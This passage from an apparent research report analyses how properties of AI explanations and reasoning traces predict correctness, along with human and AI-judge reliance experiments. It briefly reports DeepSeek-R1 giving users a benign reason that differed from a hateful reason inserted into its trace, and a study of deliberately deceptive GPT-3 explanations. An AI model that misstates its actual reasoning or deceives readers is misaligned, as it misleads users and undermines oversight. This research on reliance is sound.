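|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, hedged | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Easy, unhedged | 160 | 144 | 90% |
| Hard, hedged | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| Hard, unhedged | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All hedged | 200 | 84 | 42% |
| All unhedged | 200 | 156 | 78% |

Hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be right at each level of difficulty. But across both sets combined, 42 per cent of hedged answers are right, compared with 78 per cent of unhedged ones, because 160 of the 200 hedged answers are to hard questions. A logistic regression on hedging alone would give unhedged answers 4.9 times the odds of being right. The AUROC would be 0.69, about the same as for grounding in the earlier example.

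The pooled figures are still useful to someone who gets a single answer and can't tell how hard the question is, because a hedge is evidence that the question is hard. But they don't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a case where the groups are languages. Models' answers depended more on their written reasoning in languages where the models were less confident, with a correlation of −0.97 between the language averages. Among answers in the same language, the correlation was −0.01.

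Several features of reasoning traces change with problem difficulty. In *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching street photographs to maps, Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces on harder items. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that responses to mathematics problems grew longer with each difficulty level. According to *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), models also propose more hypotheses as problems get harder.

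### Subtracting each question's average

To remove the effect of difficulty, researchers can sample many answers to each question and compare them only with each other. For every answer, they subtract the question's average from the property score, and the question's share of right answers from the answer's own mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They then correlate what remains:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢⱼ* − *x̄ᵢ*)(*yᵢⱼ* − *ȳᵢ*) ÷ √(Σ(*xᵢⱼ* − *x̄ᵢ*)² × Σ(*yᵢⱼ* − *ȳᵢ*)²),

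where *xᵢⱼ* is the property score of answer *j* to question *i*, *yᵢⱼ* is its mark, and the bars denote the question's averages.

In this invented example, a model answers two questions four times each:

| | Length of each explanation, in words | Average length | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 100 (wrong), 200 (right), 300 (right), 400 (right) | 250 | 75% |
| Hard question | 600 (wrong), 700 (wrong), 800 (wrong), 900 (right) | 750 | 25% |

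For each question, the shortest explanation comes with a wrong answer and the longest with a right one. The within-question correlation between length and correctness is 0.77. Without subtracting each question's averages, the correlation is −0.18, so longer explanations would seem slightly less likely to come with a right answer.

If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, subtracting their average mark leaves every mark at zero, so the question adds no information about correctness. The results therefore apply only to questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and any given benchmark has fewer of these for a stronger model.

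A mixed model does much the same job within a logistic regression:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *β₀* + *β₁m* + *u*,

where *m* is the property and *u* is a separate adjustment for each question, which is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The fitting procedure pulls these adjustments towards zero, which makes them more stable when a question has few answers. As a side effect, some of the difference between questions can leak back into *β₁* if harder questions tend to have higher values of *m*. Adding each question's average of *m* as another term prevents this.

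The correlations within and between questions can have opposite signs in real data too. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed about 4,000 attempts by people at H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Successful attempts at a given puzzle took about 27 per cent longer than failed ones, but people spent less time on puzzles with higher success rates. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so successful and failed attempts took about the same time overall.

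### Length, re-checking and abandoned steps

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) report the largest within-question study of reasoning traces. They tested ten models with visible reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini and GPT-oss-120B, all since overtaken by newer models. The questions were 300 American mathematics competition problems from the HARP dataset and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 16 times.

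Length was the number of characters in the trace. To measure re-checking, a program split the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check", and an AI judge labelled each piece as progress or review. Review included checking, restating and backtracking. The re-checking score was the share of the text labelled as review. In a validation sample, the judge's labels matched the researchers' for about 89 per cent of the text (kappa = 0.77).

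For abandoned steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram with one node per step, and coloured the nodes that belonged to failed attempts. The score, called the failed-step fraction, is

number of failed steps ÷ number of all steps.

A trace with 20 steps, 5 of them in abandoned branches, scores 0.25. A step counts as "failed" if it belongs to an abandoned line of reasoning, whether or not the step is true, so a trace can score 0 and still end in a wrong answer.

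For most models, shorter traces were more often right than longer ones for the same question, as were traces with a smaller share of re-checking. Claude 3.7 was an exception on mathematics, where more re-checking went with right answers. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor. A lower fraction went with right answers for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Mixed models gave results consistent with the correlations.

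The links were clearest on the harder mathematics problems. On easier ones, a few of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more re-checking. The timing of the first failed step made almost no difference, so the amount of abandoned reasoning seems to matter more than when it occurs.

Claude may have recognised some wrong answers and therefore marked more steps as failed, as GPT-4o may have done in the quiz tournament. Feng and colleagues reduced this risk by asking only for the diagram, not a verdict on the answer, and Claude was the weakest at mathematics of the models they later compared. The sampling is another possible weakness. For most models, the 16 traces came from four temperature settings, which control how random the output is. If higher settings produce both longer traces and more mistakes, subtracting the question's average does not remove that effect.

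A correlation can also miss a relationship that rises and then falls. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each trace's length was from the average for right answers to the same question. On questions that the Qwen3 models solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, accuracy was highest near that average and fell for both much shorter and much longer traces. Length mattered little on easier questions, where nearly all the answers were right, or on harder ones, where nearly all were wrong. The peak may be partly due to the method, because right answers tend to be close to their own average length.

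Re-checking is linked more favorably to correctness in some studies that pool questions. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) examined 500 traces from five models and found that explicit checks near the beginning and end were associated with right answers, while long stretches of exploring were associated with wrong ones. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), which analyzed 9,132 mathematics traces, the strongest sign of a right answer was a move from applying a method to evaluating the result.

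Neither study compares answers to the same question, so question difficulty could account for part of the disagreement with Feng and colleagues. The measures also differ. A brief check at the end of a trace counts in the trace's favour in both pooled studies but barely changes the share of text devoted to review.

The value of backtracking also depends on the task. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions and raised it on counterfactual arithmetic. The paper also found that changing only the first word of a trace, for example from "Okay" to "Let", could make a model reason very differently about the same question.

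Comparing answers to the same question can still confuse differences in correctness with differences between models. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared 105 pairs of traces in which Llama3-8B got a problem wrong and Qwen3-14B got it right. The traces differed in length, backtracking and density of checks, but these differences may only reflect how the two models write.

### Selecting traces and editing them

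Feng and colleagues argue that abandoned steps cause wrong answers, and support this with two experiments. In one, each model answered the 30 AIME 2025 problems 64 times. For each problem, they selected the answer whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. This raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 per cent compared with picking at random. Accuracy also rose for every model on GPQA-Diamond. Selecting the shortest trace, or the one with the least re-checking, usually helped less.

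The experiment selects among traces without changing them, so it doesn't show that abandoned steps cause errors, although the paper describes it as causal evidence. Selection would work just as well if abandoned steps were only a symptom of confusion. The experiment is a good test of whether abandoned steps predict errors, and it is practical because selection needs no answer key.

The published error bars on the gain are too narrow because they account for variation among the 64 answers but not for the choice of problems. With only 30 problems, a gain of 5 to 13 percentage points is about two to four problems. Feng and colleagues also did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of taking the most common of the 64 answers.

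On 180 HARP problems, the same selection again improved accuracy for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek-R1. For the Qwen models, however, picking the shortest trace or the one with the least re-checking reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the problems in training. Another possibility is that some responses were cut off or empty, since those would be the shortest.

In the other experiment, Feng and colleagues intervened directly by editing the traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B and cut each off just after a failed branch. The model then continued each trace eight times, with the branch left in, deleted or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

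| Model | Failed branch | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised the success rate by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Replacing it with a summary usually helped almost as much, which suggests that the details of the failed attempt do more harm than the information that it failed. The exception is the first failed branch in GPT-oss-120B's traces, where a summary raised the success rate by only 1.5 points.

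The causal claim is weaker because all the edited traces had ended in a wrong answer. Such traces are likely to contain a mistake, and deleting any part of one and letting the model continue from an earlier point gives the model another chance to avoid it. Some improvement might therefore follow even if the deleted part were not a failed branch. The experiment had no control that deleted successful stretches of the same length, which would have shown how much of the gain is specific to failed branches.

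The results also don't cover traces that ended in a right answer. In those traces, an abandoned branch may have ruled out a tempting mistake that the model could make later if the branch were deleted. Deleting failed branches from all traces might therefore help by much less than 8 to 14 points, or even do harm.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, avoid part of this problem because they did not require the tested model to fail a question before including it. They gave models a question with a wrong draft solution, told them to check the draft before answering, and compared the results with answers to the same question without a draft. The drafts lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 per cent in most cases. On a number puzzle, the models' solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than the solutions they wrote without it. Telling the models that the draft was wrong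 did not fully restore accuracy.

Stronger models lost much less accuracy. Averaged over selected problems from four mathematics competitions, a single wrong draft lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points for GPT-oss-20B, about 3 for GPT-5 and about 2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Wrong reasoning in the context therefore causes further mistakes, but the effect may be small in current models. A complete draft in the prompt also differs from a branch that the model itself tried and abandoned. Even if the causal effect is small, abandoned steps could still predict wrong answers, because a model probably abandons more attempts on questions that are hard for it.

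He, Zhou and colleagues also tested length in an experiment, training Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty for long traces. The traces became shorter at every level of difficulty, but accuracy improved mainly on questions that the model had previously solved 25 to 50 per cent of the time. Part of that improvement could be chance, since a model that was unlucky on a question the first time tends to do better on a second attempt.

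### Hedging, repetition and self-contradiction

Wang also compared right and wrong traces from reasoning models, adjusting for trace length, model and question. On the H-ARC puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters than right ones. On Cortes, a set of questions about relations between things, the share of five-word sequences that were repeats was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces.

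Neither result held on the other task. Hedging did not clearly differ between right and wrong traces on Cortes, where each model made only five to eight errors, and repetition was, if anything, slightly higher in right traces on H-ARC. Wang had only one trace per model for each question, so the regressions compare different models' attempts at the same question. They adjust for each model's usual style but can't show whether a model hedges more in its wrong attempts at a question than in its right ones.

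In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared traces of similar length instead. A small model, Nemotron-4B, made 32 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The researchers sorted the 960 traces into five groups by length and, within each group, counted several behaviors in right and wrong traces.

The clearest difference was in recomputation, measured by counting numbers that appeared in calculations at least three times. In the shortest group, wrong traces had 14.6 such numbers per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. In the next group, the figures were 9.9 and 5.2. Only the longest group showed no such gap. Phrases that signal a self-contradiction, such as "can't be right", were also more common in wrong traces than in right ones of the same length, but they appeared less than once per 2,000 words. Hedging was equally common in right and wrong traces, at about one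 hedge per 200 words.

Traces of equal length can still come from different problems. A problem that requires a lot of arithmetic may produce more recomputation and more wrong answers, even if recomputing doesn't affect whether any single attempt is correct. Lee and colleagues had 32 traces per problem, enough to compare traces within each problem, but they do not report doing so. Difficulty is less likely to explain the lack of a difference in hedging, because harder problems would be expected to create one.

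Self-contradiction can also be a sign of good reasoning. On a geometry problem, a version of Nemotron-4B that Lee and colleagues had trained to correct itself flagged an impossibility four times, traced the trouble to a mistake about where two of the circles touch, and reached the right answer. A version with ordinary training tried eight sets of numbers without flagging a contradiction and ran out of space. But on AIME 2025, the self-correcting version flagged more contradictions than a competing version and was less accurate (47.5 against 50.3 per cent).

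The important factor is probably whether the trace resolves the contradiction. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of inferring the best explanation for a set of observations, counted only unresolved contradictions and found more of them in wrong traces, starting from the first steps. It compared traces within each dataset, not among answers to the same question.

The evidence on hedging is mixed. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* found more tentative words in wrong explanations and more causal words, such as "because" and "therefore", in right ones, but it pooled all the questions. Sadi and colleagues used a mixed model and still found a link. The models hedged in 24.7 per cent of wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of right ones. The odds ratio of 2.45 is fairly large, but hedges were so rare that they separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance.

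Counting hedges may work poorly because a hedge often doesn't indicate that the answer is still open. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace at which the model's answer had settled, and found that sentences beginning with "wait" or "but" were common both before and after it. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) therefore also counts checking phrases, and divides the number of hedges by the number of checking phrases plus one. A trace with six hedges scores 2 if it has two checks and 6 if it has none. Higher scores indicated greater uncertainty in all 21 of the paper's test runs.

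### Hidden reasoning and visible explanations

Most of these results are about text that users seldom see. Reasoning models write a trace, often a very long one, and then a separate response for the user. Feng and colleagues measured only the trace. The main exception is Sadi and colleagues' study, which counted hedges in the visible answers.

Some companies no longer release full reasoning traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Many Claude models omit even the summary by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Outside researchers therefore can't calculate the failed-step fraction for newer Claude models, although they can for open-weight models, whose traces remain visible.

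A summary may condense abandoned attempts into a sentence or leave them out, and a final explanation usually presents only the successful line of reasoning. A short, direct explanation could therefore follow a trace full of dead ends, whereas the study by Feng and colleagues linked right answers to short traces. The explanation can also differ from the trace in content. In one case in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted into DeepSeek-R1's trace a hateful reason for leaving Einstein off a list, but the model told the user that the list focused on later scientists.

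## Experiments on human readers and AI judges

A property that predicts correct answers helps readers only if they notice it and give it the right weight. To test this, researchers show people answers known to be right or wrong, vary the explanations, and count how many answers of each kind people accept. An explanation may help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only make them more willing to accept any answer.

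### Readers' own ratings

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to check answers to questions about short passages of text. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, with the passage always in view. One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The answer in the passage is "Khagan", but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", another posthumous honour that the passage mentions.

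Thirty participants received no explanation. Another 45 received a text by a person, a text by ChatGPT or a sentence from the passage, and 61 saw the passage with some words highlighted. After deciding whether each answer was correct, participants who had an explanation rated its quality, how much it helped and how much mental effort the decision took.

In this study, readers' ratings predicted whether the answer was correct. Participants rated explanations of correct answers higher for quality and helpfulness, and reported less effort with them. This was true for both text explanations and highlights, and the answer's correctness affected the ratings more than the type of explanation did.

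But the readers could often tell whether an answer was right without any explanation. Participants who saw no explanations judged 76 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 73 per cent for those who saw them. Someone who has already found "Khagan" in the passage will naturally rate an explanation for a different answer poorly. So the ratings may mostly reflect what readers had already concluded from the passage. A stricter test would use only the answers that readers accepted, and check whether they still rated the explanations of the correct ones higher.

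Readers missed many errors, so that test would have plenty of cases to use. They accepted 515 of the 544 right answers but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones. As a yes-or-no predictor of correctness, their verdicts have an AUROC of 0.73.

Comparing participants instead of answers reverses the result. Participants who found the explanations more helpful overall judged fewer answers correctly (correlation −0.26), and so did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Nearly everyone accepted the right answers, so a participant's score depended mainly on how many wrong answers they rejected, and sceptical participants rejected more. Scepticism would have helped less if the set had contained fewer wrong answers.

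*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 American adults who had no passage to check. Each got eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was.

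Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7.

| Response included | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Links | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and links | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Readers who saw only the explanations rated those for right and wrong answers almost identically. Given the spread of the ratings, the AUROC works out to about 0.50 for explanations alone and 0.60 for explanations with links. Readers' ratings seem to predict correctness mainly when readers have something to check the explanation against.

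### Accepting more or judging better

A method called signal detection theory separates a reader's ability to tell right from wrong answers from the reader's general willingness to accept. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* applies it to AI judges with two formulas:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ × [*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) + *z*(share of right answers rejected)]

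The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A reader who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a *d′* of 0, and readers who are better at telling them apart have higher values. If the underlying judgements follow bell curves of equal width, a *d′* of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A lower *c* means the reader is more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

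The same formulas work for human readers. The table applies them to the percentages that Kim and colleagues published.

| Response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

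Explanations made readers accept more right answers (up 11 points) and more wrong ones (up 4.6 points), but Kim and colleagues do not report the difference between these increases as statistically significant. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant. Adding an explanation to the links raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

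The negative values of *d′* occur because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the pilot participants had answered correctly. For these questions, the wrong answer usually looked more plausible from the start. On ordinary questions, readers would probably do better in all four conditions, and explanations could have a different effect.

Explanations also made readers more confident in their final answers, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale when the AI was right and 0.55 when it was wrong. They reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71 to 28 per cent for right answers and from 65 to 28 per cent for wrong ones, where a question might have exposed the error.

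Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer, even when the longer-explained answers were no more accurate. Readers who saw the models' default explanations also overestimated how often the models were right. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence.

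Readers respond to some useful signs, such as self-contradiction. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the twelve for right answers did. One of the three put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Readers accepted wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it did not.

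Most readers accepted the wrong answer even when the explanation contained a contradiction. The comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers did not plant the contradictions, so readers may have found those three wrong answers less believable for other reasons. A controlled test would show the same explanation to two groups of readers, with the contradiction for one group and without it for the other.

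### A quality score for readers who cannot see the image

He and colleagues tested whether a score could help readers judge an answer without seeing the evidence. Participants read a question about a photograph and LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answer and explanation, but did not see the photograph. They marked the answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. Each condition had 30 participants, who judged ten answers each.

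Some participants saw only the explanation. Others also saw a percentage, described on screen as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct. In the main condition, the percentage was the product of the scores for visual fidelity (how well the explanation matches the image) and contrastiveness (how well it rules out other answers). In a control condition, it was a random number.

| Shown with the explanation | Verdicts correct | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Unsure |
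|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| Random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| Combined score | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% |

The first column leaves out the "unsure" responses. The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points. The random number cut over-reliance by 10 points without making readers noticeably more accurate. Readers also rejected more right answers and were unsure more often, so seeing a number, which was often low, seems to have made them more cautious about every answer.

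If "unsure" counts as not accepting, *d′*, the signal detection measure of how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, is 0.52 with the explanation alone, 0.49 with the random number and 1.01 with the combined score. The random number changed only how willing readers were to accept an answer, so a fall in over-reliance is poor evidence on its own that a score is informative.

Half of the answers in the test were wrong, but LLaVA was right on 69.6 per cent of the full set of 500 questions. If readers accepted right and wrong answers on the full set at the same rates as they did in the test, those with only the explanation would judge about 69 per cent correctly, no better than someone who accepted every answer. Those with the combined score would judge about 78 per cent correctly. The gain would shrink from 11 points to about 9 but remain useful.

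The choice of test questions may also have made the scores look somewhat better, because He and colleagues drew 50 candidate sets of 100 questions and selected the one on which visual fidelity and contrastiveness had the lowest calibration error.

Readers paid little attention to what the score was supposed to mean. Their accuracy was 70.2 per cent when they were told that the combined score measured general confidence, 67.5 per cent when told that it measured match with the image, and 68.5 per cent when told that it measured ruling out the alternatives. Better-calibrated scores tended to help more, but that comparison covers only four kinds of score.

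For visual fidelity, a short description worked better than a number. The description listed up to two details that the AI checker had confirmed in the image and up to two that it had not. Participants who saw it were right 68.6 per cent of the time and accepted 45.3 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 62.9 and 58.7 per cent for those who saw the number. For contrastiveness, participants who saw the description were right slightly less often than those who saw the number (61.3 against 64.1 per cent).

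In a follow-up experiment, each participant saw the answer first, then the explanation, and then the score or description. In the seven groups that judged everyday photographs, an average of 71 per cent of responses were "unsure" when participants had seen only the answer, and 24 per cent once they had read the explanation. Among the participants who gave a verdict, the share who were right barely changed, from about 59 to 60 per cent. The explanations made people more willing to give a verdict, which greatly increased the number of both correct and wrong verdicts.

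### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations chosen to mislead, whereas the wrong answers in the experiments described so far were ordinary mistakes or came with routine justifications. They had GPT-3 complete "This is true because" and "This is false because" for the same headlines. They filtered the results for relevance and checked each one by hand, which left 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each.

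The researchers analysed headline ratings from 589 people. Participants scored each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from the AI and could then change their score. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The combined drop for true headlines was about 2.4 points on a scale that spans four points.

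Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, reading level, sentiment or subjectivity, so these surface properties would not have warned readers. The comparison used 56 explanations and could have missed small differences, but its result is consistent with the weak results for readability formulas in the quiz tournament.

The researchers marked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the label. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when it would not. Belief did not clearly differ for true headlines that the AI had labelled false. Readers can thus sometimes use faulty logic as a warning, but a deceptive explanation without this flaw is more convincing. Wrong answers often come with coherent reasoning, so this warning will often be missing.

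Readers who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a short test of resisting first intuitions made no clear difference. Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of real knowledge, so the result does not show that experts are easier to fool.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest feedback often agreed with what readers already believed, leaving less room for their ratings to move. The researchers did not preregister this comparison.

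AI judges respond to plausible explanations much as people do. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. For each item, only the explanation changed. The table shows the average change in *c* compared with no explanation. A negative value means the judges became more willing to accept the answer.

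| Explanation | Change in *c* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary justification, written after the answer | −0.39 |
| Chain of thought, written with the answer | −0.45 |
| Argument using a persuasion technique | −0.39 |
| Empty, with no content specific to the question | +0.08 |
| Mismatched, taken from another question | +0.95 |

With an ordinary justification, the judges rejected fewer wrong answers (29.7 per cent, down from 42.4) and fewer right ones (12.6 per cent, down from 23.3). These averages give a *d′* of 0.54 without the justification and 0.61 with it. The paper finds no clear change in *d′* for any of the three plausible types, so the judges accepted more answers without becoming clearly better or worse at telling which were right.

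Explanations persuaded the judges only when they supported the particular answer. Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter. Explanations taken from another question made them much stricter, and they rejected correct answers 30.7 percentage points more often.

The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to dense factual detail. How rhetorical an explanation sounded did not correlate with how much it lowered the rejection of wrong answers, and an ordinary justification lowered it as much as the techniques did on average. This makes the problem harder to avoid, because models write ordinary justifications by default.

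Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. In a set with mostly right answers, a judge that accepts more answers could have higher overall accuracy while missing more errors.

The effect also varied widely between models. Among the eight open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when they saw a plausible explanation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose slightly. Luna also rejected fewer right answers when they came with an ordinary justification, so the explanations seem to have helped it. But on a second set of questions, about locating objects in images, Luna also rejected fewer wrong answers when it saw explanations.

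### When an explanation lets the reader check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail to improve people's decisions because they don't let people verify the AI's answer. In their view, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it allows this, even if it is easy to understand or describes how the AI reasoned. Pafla and colleagues apply the point to highlighted words, which may show what is relevant in a text but usually don't let the reader confirm the answer.

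An explanation can let people verify the answer to a maze. Finding the way out takes effort, but anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it crosses a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes for this reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard. Explanations made little difference when the maze was easy, presumably because people could solve it themselves.

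An explanation helps only if checking the answer with it is easier than working out the answer without it. The results of Pafla and colleagues also fit this pattern. Their passages were only 125 to 175 words long, so participants could find the answer about as quickly as they could check an explanation. None of the explanations made participants significantly more accurate than having no explanation, although the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

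The drug question from the beginning of the report is at the other extreme. An explanation might say that one drug slows the breakdown of the other in the liver. A pharmacologist can check that claim, but a patient can only judge whether it sounds right. Whether an explanation helps someone verify an answer can therefore depend on what they already know, which may be part of why expert quiz players did well on the few occasions when they relied on explanations.

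Other studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance are mostly compatible with the argument. Pafla and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Morrison and colleagues in which causal explanations written by people reduced over-reliance in visual decisions. Participants could presumably compare those explanations with an image. OpenAI's experiment in training models to write mathematics solutions that are easier to check also fits, although the same training could make wrong solutions harder to spot.

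An explanation can also help readers by contradicting itself, which exposes an error even if the explanation could never have proved the answer correct. The explanation about Brazil gave readers no way to confirm the right answer from an outside source, but they could tell by simple division that something was wrong.

The image experiment is consistent with Fok and Weld, even though the combined score helped people who could not verify anything themselves. The help came from the score, not the explanation. An AI checker had compared the explanation with the image, and the participants were in effect relying on its verification. Their gain depended on how good the checker was, which they could not judge.

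Being able to check an answer also doesn't help people who don't check it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time and still ended up with the AI's wrong answer the other 63 per cent. Participants who had links but ignored them answered correctly 24.2 per cent of the time. Those who clicked may have been more careful people anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links.

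In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions while thinking aloud. Participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. For example, one question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size for the board. One participant at first accepted its answer, then opened the sources, noticed the error and corrected it.

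Explanations swayed most of the AI judges, even though the judges had access to the evidence throughout. The clearest case is a set of 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93.2 per cent of these questions correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of the wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent, so they evidently did not always use their ability to verify the answers.

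One remedy is to make the reader form a view before relying on the AI. Telling AI judges to answer the question themselves first increased their rejection of wrong answers by 13 per cent relative to the level with persuasive explanations. Telling them to decide conservatively increased it by 25 per cent, though the effect across models ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points to a loss of 1 point. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on healthy food choices that limited people's access to the AI's recommendations so that they had to think for themselves. This reduced over-reliance, but participants found it more mentally demanding, which could discourage people from using such a system outside an experiment.

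## What single-property tests miss, and what combining properties adds

Gor and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of the 57 properties in the quiz tournament. This leaves confounding in, although they write that it isolates each property's contribution, "avoiding confounds from correlated predictors". When grounding is the only property in a regression, its coefficient includes the effect of everything that tends to accompany grounding, such as a stronger agent or an easier question.

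Separate regressions avoid collinearity. If two properties nearly always occur together, few answers have only one of them, so a regression containing both can't estimate their separate contributions precisely. In a linear regression on two properties with a correlation of *r*, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²). At a correlation of 0.95, the standard errors are 3.2 times as large as for uncorrelated properties. A regression on one property has a smaller standard error, but its coefficient mixes that property's contribution with part of the other's.

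### Two properties that track the same thing

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 480 of the 600 correct answers and 160 of the 400 incorrect ones had grounded explanations. Suppose the judge also marks 90 per cent of grounded explanations and 10 per cent of ungrounded ones as displaying expertise, and that these rates are the same for correct and incorrect answers.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
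|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, displays expertise | 432 | 144 | 75% |
| Grounded, no expertise | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| Ungrounded, displays expertise | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Ungrounded, no expertise | 108 | 216 | 33% |
| All that display expertise | 444 | 168 | 72.5% |
| All that do not | 156 | 232 | 40.2% |

Displayed expertise does not predict correctness among either grounded or ungrounded explanations, although it looks like a strong predictor when tested alone, with an odds ratio of 3.9, an AUROC of 0.66 and a Wald ratio of 9.9. In a regression with both properties, expertise has a coefficient of zero, and the AUROC stays at 0.70, the value for grounding alone.

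For a linear regression, a simple formula gives the size of the confounding:

*s* = *b₂* + *b₁d*.

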